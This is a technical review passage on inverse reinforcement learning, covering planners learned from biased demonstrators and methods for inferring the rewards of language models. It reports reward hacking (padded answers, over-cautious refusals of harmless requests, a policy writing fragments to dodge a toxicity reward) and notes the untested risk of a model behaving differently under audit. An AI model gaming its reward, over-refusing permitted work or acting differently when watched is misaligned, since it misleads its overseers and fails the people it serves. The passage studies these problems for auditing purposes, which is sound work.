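Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list of biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network has learned to imitate the demonstrator's planning, the learner holds it fixed and uses gradient descent to find the reward that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour on a new map.

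Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that learning both how the demonstrator plans and what its rewards are requires further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps, and they test two versions. In the first, the learner knows the true rewards for 7,000 maps and infers them for another 1,000. In the second, it knows none of the rewards but assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts to the demonstrator while the learner infers the rewards.

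The experiment tested the method on 12 simulated demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 cells. Some gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the demonstrators also made random mistakes. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Learner's planner | Average of all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
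|---|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal planner | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network trained on maps with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts near optimal, then adjusts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network that starts at random, then adjusts | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner for a near-optimal demonstrator | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

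Learning the planner was better on average than assuming a fixed one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit is "dwarfed" by the inaccuracy of neural planners, since an exact planner reached 98.1% with an optimal demonstrator. Their full results support the method more than this suggests. The exact planner did better with all six demonstrators that made no random mistakes, including the biased ones, but its performance fell sharply with several of the others, and its average was well below those of the two successful learned planners.

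Learning the demonstrator's planner still requires strong assumptions. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may well use different shortcuts for different tasks, so a planner learned from someone's driving may not explain their spending. The method also needs either thousands of demonstrations with known rewards, which few people could supply, or the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal. That assumption is least safe when the biases are large, which is when a learned planner would be most useful.

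The network that started at random, which used neither assumption, inferred almost worthless rewards. Yet it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes, more than any other planner in the table. It had found a combination of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour well but differed from the one that produced it. Testing predictions on new behaviour, a standard check in machine learning, would have ranked this network best of the six.

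## Inferring the rewards of language models

In some ways a language model is an ideal demonstrator. Researchers can run it as often as they like on any prompt, and with open models they can compare its behaviour before and after a round of training. If they chose the training reward themselves, they can also check an inferred reward against the real one. They have applied IRL to language models for its two usual purposes, to learn what a model's training has taught it to pursue and to get a reward for training other models.

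### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the token MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. Transitions are therefore deterministic, and there is usually no discounting. The alternative is to treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as a single action. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that most work on alignment takes this one-step view, and argue that multi-step reasoning needs the token MDP.

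Both views leave the same ambiguity. Under maximum causal entropy, behaviour shows how the total rewards of different responses to a prompt compare, but not how each total is divided among the tokens. Suppose a model continues "The cat lay on the" with "warm mat", and the reward is 1 for "warm" and 2 for "mat". A reward of 3 for "warm" and 0 for "mat" leads to the same behaviour, as long as every other word that could follow "warm" also loses 2. This is potential shaping. Fu and colleagues' method of removing it doesn't work here because their proof requires states that share predecessors, and a text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token.

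The Boltzmann form of the behavioural model always fits language models, because they choose each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This fit isn't evidence of whether a model has goals, since the reward log π(a|s) fits any such policy.

### Learning from the difference between two models

The likelihood of a demonstrated response depends on every other response the demonstrator could have given, so it includes a sum over all possible texts. In a comparison between two responses, this sum cancels. The resulting formula, usually called the Bradley–Terry model, is the one Brown and colleagues applied to Atari trajectories.

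Some methods turn demonstrations into comparisons. They give the same prompt to a model before and after training and label the trained model's response as the winner, although nobody has judged either response. In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, the learner has to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four from the original model. The underlying assumption is that

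π_trained(response) = π_original(response) · exp(R) / Z,

which is the exact solution when training maximises a reward minus a suitably scaled penalty for moving away from the original model. With unlimited data, the inferred reward is then log(π_trained/π_original), plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose someone asks whether cats can eat chocolate. The original model says no 80% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time. A learner that saw only the trained model would infer that "no" is worth ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 more than "yes". The contrast between the models gives ln(0.9/0.8) − ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.81, because it measures only what training changed. If both models flattered their users equally often, the contrast would give flattery no reward. An auditor using this method can therefore miss tendencies the model had before training. The contrast also includes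 side effects of training that the designer never rewarded.

### Rewards for single tokens

The most common way of learning from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict each token of example responses. It is behavioural cloning applied to text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is also a special case of IQ-Learn, the method that learns soft Q-values directly. Without discounting or a penalty on large rewards, IQ-Learn maximises, for each demonstration,

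Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0),

where the sum runs over the tokens. As before, this is the demonstration's reward minus the best possible score. Each V(s_{t+1}) is the starting value for the next token, so the terms can be regrouped as

Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)],

since the value after the last token is zero. Each term in this sum is log π(a_t|s_t), so the total is the log-likelihood that fine-tuning maximises.

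Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning learns a reward as well as a policy. But the equivalence could equally mean that this version of IQ-Learn is only behavioural cloning. Adding the same number to the scores of all the tokens available in a state changes the implied rewards but not the likelihood, so the demonstrations provide no evidence for one set of rewards over another. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, but the theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the equivalence omits.

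They then use the fine-tuned model to build a reward for each token. Using log π alone would favour short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token lowers the total. So they subtract the log-probability that the same model gave the token halfway through fine-tuning. The reward again contrasts two models, and reinforcement learning on it pushes the model further in the direction it moved during the second half of fine-tuning.

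Li and colleagues tested this method on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of instructions and GPT-4o as the judge. The new versions beat the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, without any new prompts or demonstrations. Without the subtraction, they won 40% to 51%. In one example, the researchers changed a correct calculation of overtime pay to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens barely changed. Behaviour alone can't show that this division of the reward is the right one, but the division can still be useful for training, as with other forms of shaping.

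Wu and colleagues train a separate network to reward each token of a solution to a maths or coding problem. Their method is close to guided cost learning, with the policy's own solutions as the samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations, four for each of 7,000 problems per subject. Training was unstable at first, so Wu and colleagues counted the policy's correct solutions as demonstrations and trained the network to score down only the incorrect ones. This helped, but it means the reward network learned from an answer checker as well as from the demonstrator.

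On five maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on both the learned reward and a reward for correct final answers averaged 41.6%, compared with 38.4% for training on final answers alone and 25.7% for behavioural cloning. Adding the learned reward helped a 3-billion-parameter model less, raising its average from 31.7% to 33.5%. The learned reward had only a twentieth to a tenth of the weight of the final-answer reward in these tests. Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller model's policy on the learned reward alone, and its score on one maths benchmark rose by 13.6 percentage points. This is good evidence for apprenticeship learning, though it doesn't show that the network had identified the aim of each of Claude's steps.

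### Rewards that people can read

A reward network is hard to inspect, which matters when trying to find out what a model has learned to pursue. Beigi and colleagues look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through features that don't make its responses better, such as extra length. They first checked their contrastive method on versions of Llama 2 trained on five known reward models. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. New models trained on the inferred rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

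The next step is to break the inferred reward into parts. Beigi and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They apply it to the last layer before the reward, which is linear, so each feature raises or lowers the reward by a definite amount. They then look for features that contribute unusually large amounts to the reward in known examples of hacking. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating the same point and for unnecessary caveats. For an over-cautious model they found 19, which mostly matched stock refusals and hedging.

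Penalising these features and continuing the training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The average precision of detection was 78% to 84% in the results table, lower than the figure of above 90% in the abstract. The method also needs around 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is limited to kinds of hacking that someone has already noticed.

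Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, make the whole reward readable by writing it as a Python program. Here the language model does the inferring, and the demonstrators are agents in mazes, simulated robots and people using a phone's clock app. The method works as follows:

1. The language model looks at some demonstrations and writes several candidate reward programs.
2. Each program gets a score for how well it separates the demonstrator's states from those of other agents.
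3. The language model sees examples that a program got wrong and rewrites it. The best programs survive to the next round.
4. In some tasks, an agent trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new examples for the programs to reject.

With eight demonstrations per maze task, agents trained on these programs usually did as well as agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, with 2,000 demonstrations per task, often did much worse. In one new task, which involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the program succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on the true reward. Because the mazes end on success, Sapora and colleagues used only the last state of each demonstration as a positive example, for both their method and GAIL. IRL methods don't normally have this advantage. They acknowledge that code works poorly with raw pixels and other high-dimensional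 inputs.

A person can read such a program and see, for example, whether it rewards being in the sun or being on the left. But several programs can separate the same examples perfectly, and the method returns only one. Which one it returns depends on the kind of reward program the language model tends to write, and this tendency acts as an unstated prior. For familiar tasks this prior is probably excellent, which may explain why eight demonstrations were enough.

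### The Alignment Auditor

None of these methods measures how uncertain its answer is. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) see the overconfidence of single estimates as the main weakness of earlier work. They want a posterior over a language model's possible objectives, so that an auditor can tell which conclusions the evidence supports. Several of them had also worked on *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), which used IRL to reconstruct training goals and uncovered inconsistencies in models' preferences.

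They take the one-step view. For each prompt, they pair a 20-token continuation from the original model with one from a version trained to be less toxic. They average the model's internal activity over each response to get a list of features φ, which stay fixed. The reward is θ·φ, the prior on each weight is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the likelihood is Bradley–Terry with the trained model's response as the winner. Variational inference finds an approximate posterior in which the weights are independent, each with its own mean and variance. The data arrive in five rounds, and the posterior from each round is the prior for the next.

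The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. A toxicity classifier had supplied the training reward, so Bou and colleagues knew the true reward. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's response higher in 75.2% of pairs. It scored a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the 8-billion-parameter model. For models trained to be helpful, the inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly at both sizes.

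Bou and colleagues describe the predictions as well calibrated, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points between predicted and actual frequencies for pairs. However, their reported Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is 0.053, which is too low if 24.8% of pairs are predicted wrongly. Each wrong prediction has a squared difference of more than 0.25, so the average would have to be at least 0.062. The two figures must come from different pairs or use a different formula. For single texts, Bou and colleagues fitted a curve to turn rewards into probabilities before measuring calibration, so those results partly reflect the curve.

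The posterior also responds to unfamiliar text. Its uncertainty about a response's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the response's distance from the training data. Much of this comes from the formula, though. The variance of the reward is

Σ σ_j² φ_j²,

where σ_j is the standard deviation of weight j. The features are measured from their average in the training data, so the variance grows with distance from that average whatever the model has learned. Even the prior would show the pattern, as it would for the cat's cushions.

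In a more practical test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The reward's variance distinguished responses to these prompts from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The posterior mean scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the toxicity classifier was close to chance. The variance is therefore useful for detecting such prompts, but a simple measure of distance from the training data, which needs no posterior, would probably have worked about as well, given the 0.989 correlation.

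### Does a narrower posterior mean a better answer?

Bou and colleagues' central claim is that five rounds of updating make the reward much less ambiguous. They compare the result with that of a single round, using the same 1-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Non-toxic text scored above toxic text | 79.5% | 83.2% |
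| Log-determinant of the posterior | −196 | −897 |

The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower number means a narrower posterior. With exact Bayesian updating, dividing the data into rounds makes no difference, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of all the data, and the factors can be multiplied in any order. A gap between the two columns must therefore come from different amounts of data or from the approximations.

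A rough calculation suggests that the log-determinants, −196 after one round and −897 after five, differ because of the amount of data. The model's internal state has 2,048 numbers, so there should be 2,048 weights. The log-determinants then correspond to typical standard deviations of 0.95 after one round and 0.80 after five, which are much closer than the log-determinants themselves. If the prior had a standard deviation of 1, the data contributed about 5.5 times as much information in five rounds as in one, close to what one would expect if the single round used a fifth of the data. Differences in optimisation could also play a part, since each round had its own 3,000 training steps.

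The number of weights also affects the comparison between models. The 8-billion-parameter model has a log-determinant of −1,285, which Bou and colleagues take as a sign that larger models' rewards are easier to identify. But it has 4,096 weights, so the typical standard deviation is 0.85, slightly larger than for the smaller model.

The posterior would also have narrowed if the labels had been chosen by coin toss. With a Bradley–Terry likelihood and this kind of Gaussian approximation, the best-fitting variance of each weight cannot rise from one round to the next, whatever the labels are. If the optimisation works properly, it therefore never produces the widening posterior that Bou and colleagues suggest would warn of conflicting evidence or a wrong model.

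Better evidence comes from using the inferred rewards for training. When Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as with the real classifier. However, this training used only the posterior mean, and a point estimate might have improved in the same way with more data. Bou and colleagues didn't test a point estimate. They also didn't test a cautious reward, which would score responses lower where the posterior is more uncertain. That would have used the posterior more directly and might have prevented the reward hacking in the first round.

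Even a very narrow posterior would not show that a model has the inferred goal. The posterior covers only different weights on a fixed set of features, so it leaves out rewards that depend on those features in other ways. It also leaves out Armstrong and Mindermann's alternative, that the model has no goal and has just acquired a habit of avoiding certain words.

The test was also easier than a real audit would be, because Bou and colleagues knew that the models' training had targeted toxicity. They could therefore choose prompts that would reveal it and check the answer with the same classifier. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have neither advantage. Bou and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using linear rewards, a classifier as the ground truth, and small to medium-sized models. The method has not been tested on long conversations or on a model that behaves differently when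 it detects an audit.

### Uncertainty in the reward during training and use

Other researchers use Bayesian methods to make reward models more reliable. According to Bou and colleagues, Yang and others (2024) use uncertainty to keep a model from exploiting errors in its reward, and Melo and others (2024) use it to decide which comparisons to ask people for. Cai and others (2025) treat alignment itself as Bayesian IRL and approximate the posterior over rewards with variational inference. Bou and colleagues say that Cai's group focused on efficient inference and did not test the resulting reward by training a model on it.

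Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, apply similar ideas to reasoning. Their reward for a partly finished solution is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer. Researchers can measure this by letting a model finish the solution many times and counting the successes. The method is therefore not IRL, and it avoids the ambiguity that makes goals hard to infer from behaviour. Researchers can also use these measurements to test calibration directly.

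Several small networks each predict the probability that a solution succeeds, and the learner weights them by how well they explain the observed counts of successes and failures. Suppose three networks predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for a solution that succeeds in two of four attempts. If the networks start with equal weights, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.07, 0.52 and 0.40, and the weighted average prediction is 0.50. New problems have no counts, so another network has to predict the weights.

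The learner then shifts weight towards the lower predictions, because the counts often come from a stronger model than the one that will use the reward, which makes the predictions too optimistic. In the example, a moderate shift lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.44. Qiao and colleagues describe this as a second Bayesian update, but it involves no new evidence. It is a deliberate downward correction, much like planning for bad outcomes, and would do harm if the predictions were already too low.

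On four sets of problems that combine text and images, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from 25.7 percentage points with a standard reward model to 18.6. When the researchers used the reward to choose the best of 16 answers, average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for taking the most common answer. Leaving out either the weighting by reliability or the pessimistic shift lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.
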